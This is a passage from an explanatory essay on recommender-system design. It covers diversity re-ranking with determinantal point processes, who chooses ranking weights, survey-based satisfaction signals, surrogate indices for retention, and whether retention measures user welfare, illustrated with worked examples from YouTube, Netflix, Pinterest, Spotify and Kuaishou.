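The gains in satisfaction of 0.21 and 0.66 per cent reported earlier came from other parts of the design, and the first release still used fixed weights. The automatic weights brought stability. One change to the model's architecture had moved a secondary objective by 13.15 per cent under fixed weights, but moved it by only 1.46 per cent under automatic weights. The invented site that switched to the stream after an improvement to its watch-time model had the same instability.

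### Why a single video can't be diverse

A viewer who likes one sourdough video may like nine others almost as much, in which case sorting by score will fill the page with sourdough videos. Adding a diversity bonus to each video's score can't solve this, because how much variety a video adds depends on what else is on the page. Zhao and colleagues recognised that scoring whole lists could make recommendations more diverse, but they scored each video separately because comparing many possible lists takes too long while someone waits for a page.

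Platforms therefore tend to deal with diversity in the final re-ranking step, when only a few dozen items remain. One common tool is the determinantal point process, a statistical model that favours sets of items that are both good and unlike one another. For two items with qualities $q_i$ and $q_j$ and similarity $s$, it gives the pair the score

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} q_i^2 & q_i q_j s \\ q_i q_j s & q_j^2 \end{pmatrix} = q_i^2\, q_j^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

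The survey *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) explains this determinant in two ways. It can be read as relevance minus similarity, because it is the product of the two entries that measure quality minus the product of the two that measure similarity. It can also be read geometrically. Each item is an arrow whose length is its quality, and similar items point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram the two arrows form, so even two long arrows give a small determinant if they point in almost the same direction.

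Suppose video A has a quality of 1.0. Video B has a quality of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.9 to A. Video C has a lower quality, 0.7, but a similarity of only 0.1 to A.

| Pair | Total quality | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | **1.95** | 1.0² × 0.95² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.171 |
| A and C | 1.70 | 1.0² × 0.7² × (1 − 0.1²) = **0.485** |

Ranking by quality alone selects A and B, but the determinant is much larger for A and C. C's quality could fall to 0.42 before A and B became the better pair. That is a lot of quality to give up for variety, so engineers have to tune how strongly similarity counts, which amounts to setting another weight.

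Scoring a page of ten videos requires a ten-by-ten determinant, and there are far too many possible pages to check. Systems often build the page greedily, adding whichever item raises the determinant most. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) points out that every new user then gets the same first page, which limits what the platform can learn. Its system instead draws sets at random, with probabilities proportional to their determinants. If B and C also have a similarity of 0.1, it would show A and C 44 per cent of the time, B and C 40 per cent, and A and B 16 per cent.

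### What diversity did on real platforms

YouTube has used a determinantal model on its homepage. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, report substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement. They also warn that such a model can make recommendations worse if the way it measures diversity doesn't match what users consider diverse. *CAViaR* (2023) reports that on Facebook Watch, a ranking model that took account of the other videos on the page raised engagement by 1.7 per cent and daily users by 1.5 per cent.

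The measure of similarity is itself a proxy. *Graph Exploration Matters* (2023), about the feed in the Chinese app WeChat, reports that determinantal re-ranking depends heavily on descriptions of what each item is about and suffers from clickbait. The system may treat two copies of the same gossip as different items because their headlines differ.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer YouTube system that considers why people came to the site, estimating whether a viewer wants a channel they know or one they have never watched. It chooses the first video, then chooses the second as if the viewer had rejected the first. Suppose the system estimates a 60 per cent chance that a viewer wants an unfamiliar channel, and picks a first video that such viewers would enjoy half the time and all others would reject. The overall chance of rejection is then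 70 per cent. If the viewer does reject the video, the chance that they wanted an unfamiliar channel falls to 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 43 per cent, so the second video is more likely to come from a familiar channel.

In live tests, this raised YouTube's measure of user enjoyment by 0.09 per cent and daily users by 0.05 per cent. The enjoyment measure combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality. The percentages are small, but the audience is very large. The method also seems to have given variety to people who wanted it. Viewers with a fairly strong appetite for new channels, at about the 80th percentile, saw roughly as many unfamiliar channels as before but watched 4 per cent more from them.

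Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the diversity term. As it increased, people watched a wider range of topics and more new channels, but the average relevance of the recommendations fell. The number of daily users peaked at a middle setting. They had in effect measured part of a Pareto front between diversity and relevance, and used the number of daily users to choose a point on it.

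That is a sensible choice for a company that wants people to come back. But all these tests measure how diversity affects engagement, enjoyment or daily use, so they don't show how much variety would suit a news service that wants to inform voters, even if some readers would prefer less.

### Diversity of what?

A page can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another:

| Kind of diversity | A page that has it | What the page may still lack |
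|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cooking, football and politics, all from one broadcaster | Other sources |
| Source | Reports of one football match from ten channels | Other topics |
| Viewpoint | Two columnists in one newspaper, for and against a tax | Other topics and sources |

YouTube's test of familiar and unfamiliar channels changed the mix of sources directly, and the range of topics people watched also grew. The test did not measure viewpoint, so someone could discover new channels on different subjects and still hear the same politics on all of them.

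Viewpoint diversity is the hardest of the three to reward well. A system needs a way to label opinions, and somebody has to decide which disagreements count. Counting the labels isn't enough, because a page of insults from both the left and the right would still qualify as diverse. Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more content from the other side, but also more hostility.

*Graph Exploration Matters* distinguishes diversity for one person from diversity across a whole platform, and notes that the early stages of a recommender can converge on the same popular items for everyone. Each user might then see a varied page that is much the same as everybody else's.

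The reverse can also happen. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. The improvements increased viewing overall and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender favours hits over titles it has little data about, and that better algorithms need less data to find a title's audience. Viewing became more varied across the catalogue, but each subscriber's viewing may not have. Someone who switches from a famous crime drama to a lesser-known one makes the audience's viewing more varied while still watching only crime.

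### Who chooses the weights?

In most companies, engineers choose the weights by experiment. LinkedIn's engineers balanced separate models for reactions, comments and the later effects of an action by hand before the company automated the tuning, as KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking* (2020) describes. At Amazon's Prime Video, predictions from past data were a poor guide to whether people would subscribe and stay, so the team used past data only to produce candidate settings and chose among them with live A/B tests, as *Customer long term propensity driven Prime Video page composition* describes.

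Even when a system searches for the best weights automatically, a person still has to make the central judgement, because the search needs a measure of "best". If that measure is daily use, the search will set the weight on satisfaction to whatever produces the most daily use. Some systems automate a different kind of weight. *SurvEval* (Yan and Li, 2025) scores a whole list by how far down a user is likely to read and how much each item is worth to that user. During training, its model learns how much weight to give to errors in predicting clicks, likes and other responses. But a person has to set how much each response matters, and in the paper's experiments all the responses counted equally.

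Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from published weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of X's 2026 code, reports that the ranking multiplies the predicted chance of a like by 0.5 and each predicted second spent on a post by 0.004. By these weights alone, 125 seconds count as much as a certain like. According to the analysis, this shouldn't be treated as a real exchange rate, because each signal's effect also depends on the size of the prediction. If a post has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a predicted reading time of 10 seconds, the predicted like adds 0.01 points and the time adds 0.04. Five further adjustments then change the total.

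According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter became the first major platform to release such a formula when it published an earlier one in 2023. Paying for a subscription raised the score of an author's tweets, but the code could not show how much further they would spread as a result. Measuring that takes an experiment that only the company could run.

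Users could set some of the weights themselves. If half of them want $w = 5$ and half want $w = 25$, a platform that uses the average, 15, shows everyone the tutorial. A platform that uses each person's own weight shows the stream to the first half and the tutorial to the second.

Controls like this have to work, and people have to use them. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice the large effects of real ones. So asking people whether they like a control doesn't reliably show whether it gives them any power. Stray and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which someone asks for dieting videos and the platform can infer that they have an eating disorder. Showing the videos may harm them, but to override their choice the platform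 has to act on a guess about a private medical matter.

Personal controls also can't settle how much weight to give values that concern other people. Someone who turns down the weight on civility may enjoy the arguments that follow, but the people they insult had no say in that choice.

This is one reason to involve outsiders. Stray and colleagues say the values of content creators and people who never use a platform should also matter, and suggest consulting them through surveys, interviews, participatory design or structured deliberation. They started their own list of values with four existing compilations, including one from a large BBC research project, and added ideas such as the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds among people. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities, media organisations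 and civil society groups, then rated the values and discussed them in small groups.

The process produced a broad list, but its 40 participants came from organisations that already work on AI and were not a representative sample of the public. Stray and colleagues did not intend the list to be universal, and they treat how to resolve trade-offs between values as an open problem. For example, an engineer can't work out what to do with a threatening post from a list that includes both free expression and safety.

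Floors would probably be more useful to outsiders than weights. A citizens' panel can debate whether at least 50 showings in a thousand should lead to a worthwhile view, and an auditor can check whether they did. A weight of 14.4 would give either of them little to debate or check. The panel would also need to know what would be lost by setting each possible floor, which only the platform can measure at present.

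### Can values share one scale?

A deeper objection is that some values can't be traded against each other at any rate. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale measures both. Suppose a site scores a video by the minutes people spend watching it, and subtracts 10,000 minutes for each injury it is likely to cause among people who copy it. A dangerous stunt video still gets a positive score if people watch it for more than 10,000 minutes per injury. Raising the penalty to a million minutes raises that threshold, but the site still treats enough viewing time as making up for an injury.

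Something has to go at the top of the page, so every ranking makes trades whether or not its designers admit it. Defenders of weighted sums can point this out, but it doesn't prove that every choice relies on an exchange rate between values. A person who picks the tutorial on Monday and the stream on Friday needn't have an exchange rate between learning and fun, and may just have had two good options and chosen one. An automated ranking differs because it applies the same rule to millions of people, so its trades follow a pattern that someone could have chosen differently.

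Designers can avoid deciding how much safety to trade for viewing time by putting the two values in strict order, so that viewing time matters only when two videos are equally safe. In practice, viewing time then has almost no influence, because predicted risks are rarely exactly equal. A video with a predicted risk of 0.00100 per cent would always rank above one with a risk of 0.00101 per cent, even if the second had a much longer predicted viewing time.

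Platforms can also ban some things outright, and they do remove rule-breaking posts before ranking begins, so no amount of engagement can bring them back. But software that detects banned posts makes mistakes, and someone has to decide how strict it should be. Suppose one setting catches 95 of every 100 dangerous videos and also removes 400 harmless ones, while a stricter setting catches 99 and removes 2,000 harmless ones. The stricter setting removes 1,600 more harmless videos to stop 4 more dangerous ones, or 400 for each. Choosing between the settings therefore means weighing free expression against safety, even though the ban itself is absolute.

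A floor also implies an exchange rate between viewing time and worthwhile views. In the three-video example, raising the floor from 50 to 51 worthwhile views per thousand showings reduces viewing by 14.4 minutes, the same figure as the tipping point for the weight. But the designers didn't have to decide on that rate beforehand. They chose the floor, and the rate followed from the videos available.

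I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats a weight as a discovery about what values are worth. A/B tests can find the weight that brings the most daily users, but they can't establish that daily users are the right thing to maximise. The objection is less convincing as a reason to avoid numbers, because refusing to state a weight leaves the choice to whichever engineer last adjusted the formula. If the values have no common scale, there may be several defensible points on the front and no single best one. A public broadcaster and an entertainment app could agree on every prediction about the same two videos and reasonably set different floors.

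## How can satisfaction and long-term retention be measured and rewarded?

Setting a minimum for worthwhile views only works if the platform can tell which views were worthwhile. Clicks and minutes watched aren't enough to identify them, so the obvious approach is to ask viewers.

### YouTube's valued watch time

In January 2017 YouTube began using a large, continuous survey of its viewers to help choose recommendations, Arab News reported that year. Jim McFadden, an engineer on the system, enjoyed a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace but found "nothing really in our data about how much I like this". One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had seen in the past week on a five-point scale, with "one of the best" at the top. YouTube surveyed nearly 10 per cent of its users, but its main goal was still to maximise viewing time.

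By 2021 the survey asked for a rating of one to five stars. *On YouTube's recommendation system* explains that YouTube counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. A model predicts the ratings of everyone who doesn't answer, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the model's training data.

Suppose a view in the earlier three-video example counts as worthwhile if the viewer would give the video four or five stars. Rewarding minutes selected the stream, which brings 1.20 minutes per showing. But only a quarter of its viewers find it worthwhile, so it brings 0.30 valued minutes. The tutorial brings 0.64 minutes per showing, and 80% of its viewers find it worthwhile, so it ranks first with 0.51 valued minutes. However, valued watch time still depends partly on how long people watch. If viewers watched the stream for 21 minutes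 instead of 12 and rated it just as poorly, it would bring 0.53 valued minutes and rank first again.

A stricter rule prevents this. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, describe a Google system that combines engagement $e$ with the predicted probability $p$ that the user is satisfied:

$$r = \begin{cases} e \times p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

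Under this rule, the stream gets no reward, however long people spend on it. When the engineers simply multiplied $e$ by $p$ for every item, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement did not significantly rise. With the cut-off, unsatisfying engagement fell and satisfying engagement rose.

In live tests lasting over a month, five-star answers rose by 0.48 per cent and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 per cent. Users also dismissed 3.03 per cent fewer recommendations, although the satisfaction model was not trained on dismissals. The main measure of success, satisfied engagement as predicted by a second model with different inputs, rose by 0.23 per cent. Wu and colleagues use a similar measure as the main reward in YouTube's later ranking system, so "satisfaction" there is largely a model's estimate of what people would say.

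### Who answers, and when

Few people answer these surveys. Google's response rate was about 2 per cent. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of views and gets a response to fewer than 2 per cent of those, which is less than one answer for every ten thousand views.

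The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see a survey and half of them are satisfied. If 3 per cent of the satisfied people answer but only 1 per cent of the others do, the platform gets 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones. These would suggest that 75 per cent of viewers are satisfied, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that most answers were favourable, and suggest that people are more likely to respond when they liked the item. They gave bad ratings three to five times the weight in training, which helped the model identify unsatisfying items. They then adjusted its predictions to match the mix of answers in the survey, so any bias in who responds would remain.

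The timing of a survey also affects the answers. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is playing, once someone has watched for seven seconds or half its length. This captures the experience while it is fresh, but misses people who left at once and any regret someone feels the next morning about a video they enjoyed at midnight. YouTube's question about the past week gave people time for second thoughts, but it relied on memory, and someone in a bad mood might mark down everything they had watched.

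Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2024 paper came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, report that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses four or five. A 2018 YouTube survey therefore offered one bad option and four good ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different questions until one gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

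### Can behaviour predict satisfaction?

The model that fills in missing ratings has to predict them from people's behaviour, the same evidence the survey was meant to correct. In the Google system, the satisfaction model uses the same description of users and videos as the part that learns from engagement, and one of its inputs is the time spent on the item. If it learned only that people who watch longer give more stars, valued watch time would add no information beyond watch time.

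Some evidence contradicts this. Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million ratings and found that people who had watched the same proportion of an item often rated it very differently. Surveys therefore contain information that viewing time does not. Which item it was also predicted ratings better than the time spent on it, so the model had learned something about which items people like.

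It is less clear how much the model learned. One platform at Cunningham's workshop reported that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they account for only 4 per cent of the variation. This may matter less than it seems, because one person's rating of one video is very noisy and a prediction can still be useful on average across thousands of viewers. A good test would compare videos with equal watch time and check whether the model's predictions identify the ones people rate highly. YouTube could run this test on its held-back answers, although they can't show whether the predictions are right for people who never answer.

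Li and colleagues tried to keep behavioural data from overwhelming the survey answers. Their system learns from the answers in a separate set of parameters, which can use what the main model has learned without changing it. A further training step then brings the main ranking closer to the survey model's. In two seven-day tests at Kuaishou, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both, so using the survey did not reduce engagement.

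### Why retention is hard to learn from

Retention avoids some of these problems, because every user either comes back or doesn't and nobody has to fill in a form. However, the result takes weeks to arrive and has many causes.

A common rule for planning experiments gives a sense of the noise. To detect a change of size $\delta$ in a proportion $p$, each arm of the test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

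people. If a new thumbnail raises clicks from 5 to 5.5 per cent, about 30,000 showings in each arm are enough. If a change to the ranking raises the share of users who return next month from 60 to 60.1 per cent, each arm needs about 3.8 million people. Even then, the test shows only that the new ranking as a whole was better, and not which videos brought people back.

Designers therefore look for early signals that predict retention, and they reward the system for improving them. Economists and medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to know whether a treatment works without waiting ten years.

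### The surrogate index

In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early signals into a single forecast, which they called a surrogate index. Past data give the average long-term outcome $Y$ for people with early signals $S = s$. The effect of a new treatment is then the difference in this forecast between the people who got it and those who did not:

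$$h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s], \qquad \text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{new}] - \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{old}]$$

The key assumption, known as surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome $Y$ only through the early signals, so once you know someone's signals, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict $Y$. The relationship between the signals and $Y$ must also be the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

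Suppose that people who save a video in their first week visit on an average of 10 days over the next three months, while everyone else averages 6. A new design raises the share who save a video from 20 to 30 per cent, so the index predicts 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 extra days per person. That may be right if the design helped people find videos worth saving. But if it repeatedly showed them a pop-up until they pressed the button, the extra savers are people who would have visited on 6 days anyway, and the true gain is zero or negative.

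Athey and her co-authors tested their method on a job-training programme in California. Using employment figures from the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect over nine years more precisely than if they had waited for the full nine years of data. But nobody had designed that programme to score well on the index. A recommender trained on early signals is optimised to raise them by any available means, including ones that break their link with retention, as Goodhart's law suggests.

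### Choosing signals that predict return visits

Correlation with retention is a poor guide by itself because keen users do more of everything. A Google study, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, therefore compared people who visited equally often at the start. It looked for patterns of behaviour, such as watching a wider variety of content, that predicted who would be visiting more often five months later. It then used these patterns as rewards.

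*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins. The researchers took people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for what distinguished the 4 per cent who then became active on at least three days a week. Clicking on more Pins looked like a good sign at first, but when the researchers compared each person's clicks per Pin seen with that person's usual rate, clicking more than usual was a bad sign. Saving Pins and following a chain of related ones remained good signs.

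Their model ranked a person who became a regular above one who did not about 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That is accurate enough to choose which rewards to test, but it doesn't show that the signals cause people to return. Pinterest also found that people came back about two hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. The longer sessions may not have caused the earlier returns, because someone with a kitchen to redecorate will have longer sessions and return sooner whatever the ranking does.

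The company then tested three rewards on its home feed for three to four weeks:

| Reward | Successful sessions | Time in app |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for Pins that people open and leave almost at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement with an unfamiliar subject | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A successful session is a visit with at least one action, such as a search, save or click. The first reward also raised the number of people active each week by 0.1 per cent.

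The penalty initially applied to any Pin that someone left within a second. Overall results for the home feed were good, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users, who often opened Pins briefly before doing something useful. A short test that measured only the average would not have shown this decline. Pinterest shortened the threshold for less active users to half a second, and the trend became positive for both them and more active users.

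### Rewarding a result before it arrives

Netflix faces the same delay. Aridor and colleagues say that its recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members keep subscribing. Netflix (2024) calls improving these proxies "reward engineering". A reward can use information that arrives after the recommendation, which the inputs to a ranking model cannot. A thumbs-down at the end of a series can therefore count against recommending it, even if the member spent hours watching it.

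*GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranking model, built on a large language model, that uses these judgements as weights in training. Separate reward models estimate how closely each kind of engagement is associated with long-term satisfaction, and the ranking model learns more from plays that score higher. Netflix chose this approach over more elaborate ones because it is simple, stable and efficient.

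Spotify had a harder version of the problem with new podcasts. Its ranking multiplied the chance that someone would try a show by the number of days they would then listen over the next 60. If 10 per cent of people try a show and then listen on 3 days, it scores 0.3. If 5 per cent try it and then listen on 12 days, it scores 0.6. But the system learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so it gave every new show the same default figure for listening days.

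*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that updates its forecast daily as people listen or fail to return. Suppose past shows averaged 6 listening days, with a standard deviation of 2. After ten days, early listeners to a new show seem on course for 10 listening days, with a typical error of 2. Because both figures are equally uncertain, the model weights them equally and forecasts 8. After a month the projection is still 10, but its typical error has fallen to 1, so the forecast rises to 9.2. The old system would have kept the default for another month.

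In a two-month test, people shown newly released podcasts were nearly 30 per cent more likely to try one, and listened on over 50 per cent more days per recommendation. Across all shows on the homepage shelf used for the test, listening minutes per recommendation rose by over 10 per cent, while people tried slightly fewer shows. These effects are very large for a live test, but they count only listening that began with a recommendation on that shelf, so some of the increase may have replaced listening elsewhere in the app.

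In simulations with real listening data, Zhang and colleagues also tried using a listener's return on the second day as the reward. This did much worse than updating the forecast. When the selection of shows stayed the same, it also did worse in the long run than waiting 60 days.

Kuaishou has rewarded return visits more directly. In 2023 Qingpeng Cai and colleagues described a reinforcement learning system that is trained to shorten the gaps between a user's sessions. It sets the weights used to combine predictions into a ranking score, which leaves it far fewer choices than picking individual videos would. Because very active users return soon whatever they see, it learns separate policies for more and less active people. The company reported that retention and daily users rose, and put the system into full use.

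### When less engagement pays

If short-term engagement always predicted retention, none of this would be necessary. Long tests show that the two can move in opposite directions.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A launch test lasting a week or two would have been misleading in both cases.

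Google found the same with advertising. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described experiments in which two groups of its search users saw different advertisements for a long period. Both groups then saw the same ones, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had been learned. People who had seen poor advertisements had learned to ignore advertisements, while those who had seen good ones clicked more. The researchers used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. Google later halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, expecting to recover the immediate loss of revenue as users learned to trust the rest.

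Engagement is still of some use as a guide to retention. Several platforms at Cunningham's workshop had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. The claim is that adding quality and survey signals to an engagement ranking can retain still more people. The public evidence for quality signals is good. For surveys, several platforms said that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Kuaishou's survey system has since provided a little, with a gain of 0.04 per cent in a seven-day measure of retention.

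### Is a user who comes back better off?

Companies have a good argument for treating retention as a measure of users' welfare. A misleading thumbnail can get people to click, but those who feel cheated eventually leave. A subscription service such as Netflix charges the same fee whether a member watches for two hours or forty, so it gains more from members who are glad they joined than from an extra hour of viewing.

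This supports retention as a better proxy than minutes, but still a weak one. In the earlier example from Kleinberg's model, making the content more moreish cut the net value of a visit from 4 to 1, but the user still came back, so retention would have been the same for both versions. Retention sets a low standard because it can show only that a platform has not yet become bad enough to abandon.

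Retention doesn't reliably show satisfaction, because compulsive users also come back. Spotify's engineers call the number of days on which people return to a show its "stickiness", and aim to encourage listening habits. For most podcasts, a habit is probably harmless. But a system trained to shorten the gap between sessions on a short-video app gets the same reward from someone who looks forward to opening the app as from someone who has twice deleted and reinstalled it. Netflix treats finishing a whole season in a day as a very positive sign. It often is, but some of those viewers may have lost sleep they needed before work.

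Other people can keep someone on a platform too. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, then asked again on the assumption that other students at their university would also leave:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $59 | would need $47 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

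Both apps seem valuable when each student is considered alone, since on average students wanted a substantial payment to give them up. But much of that value came from not being the only one left out, and on average the students would have paid for the apps to be gone altogether. The researchers call this a collective trap. An individual can't escape it by leaving, and someone who stays because of it appears in the platform's figures as a loyal user.

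Few of the students had experienced a campus without TikTok, so they may have been guessing what it would be like. People who need an app for work or to reach family abroad might also answer differently. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that anyone who stays on a platform is better off for having it.

### Telling the cases apart

Three kinds of user can have identical retention, but they should respond differently to some simple questions and offers:

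| | Contented user | Compulsive user | Trapped user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the next day about time spent | Mostly glad | Often regrets it | Could be either |
| Offered a tool to limit use | Not interested | Uses it | Worried about missing out |
| Paid to take a break | Returns to the old level | Uses it less afterwards | Returns because friends are there |
| Asked about everyone leaving | Would want payment | Could be either | Would pay for it |

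Real people won't fit these columns neatly, and one person can be both compulsive and trapped.

A regret survey is the cheapest of these checks. It should ask about a particular session, some hours after it ends. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking rarely shift general satisfaction with a platform enough for a test to detect, and narrower questions work better. Some platforms already ask about the last session when the next one begins, but this misses people who regretted the session so much that they never came back. The platform would have to reach them by email or through an outside survey firm.

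Paid breaks give stronger evidence because people have to act. A platform or university could pay a random group to stop using an app for a few weeks, then track their use after the payments end. If they are free to return but still use the app less two months later, some of their earlier use was probably habit that they didn't miss. To find out whether people stay only because their friends do, the researchers would also have to offer breaks to groups of friends.

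A long-running holdout group shows whether a particular reward is responsible for a change in satisfaction or retention. Some users keep the old ranking for a year or more while everyone else gets the new one. Netflix periodically runs such tests to measure its progress on personalisation. To measure welfare, a test would have to record regret and the limits people set for themselves as well as visits. It should also follow everyone who began the test, including those who quit the service. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the other 40 quit, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 60 to 75 per cent, even though nobody has become more satisfied.

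Even a long holdout can't reveal a collective trap if people are assigned to rankings individually, because their friends are still on the platform. Researchers would have to assign whole schools or universities instead, and give some of them a version that is easy to leave, perhaps with messages that also reach people outside the app. If use fell there and most students wanted it to stay low, a trap would partly explain their earlier retention.
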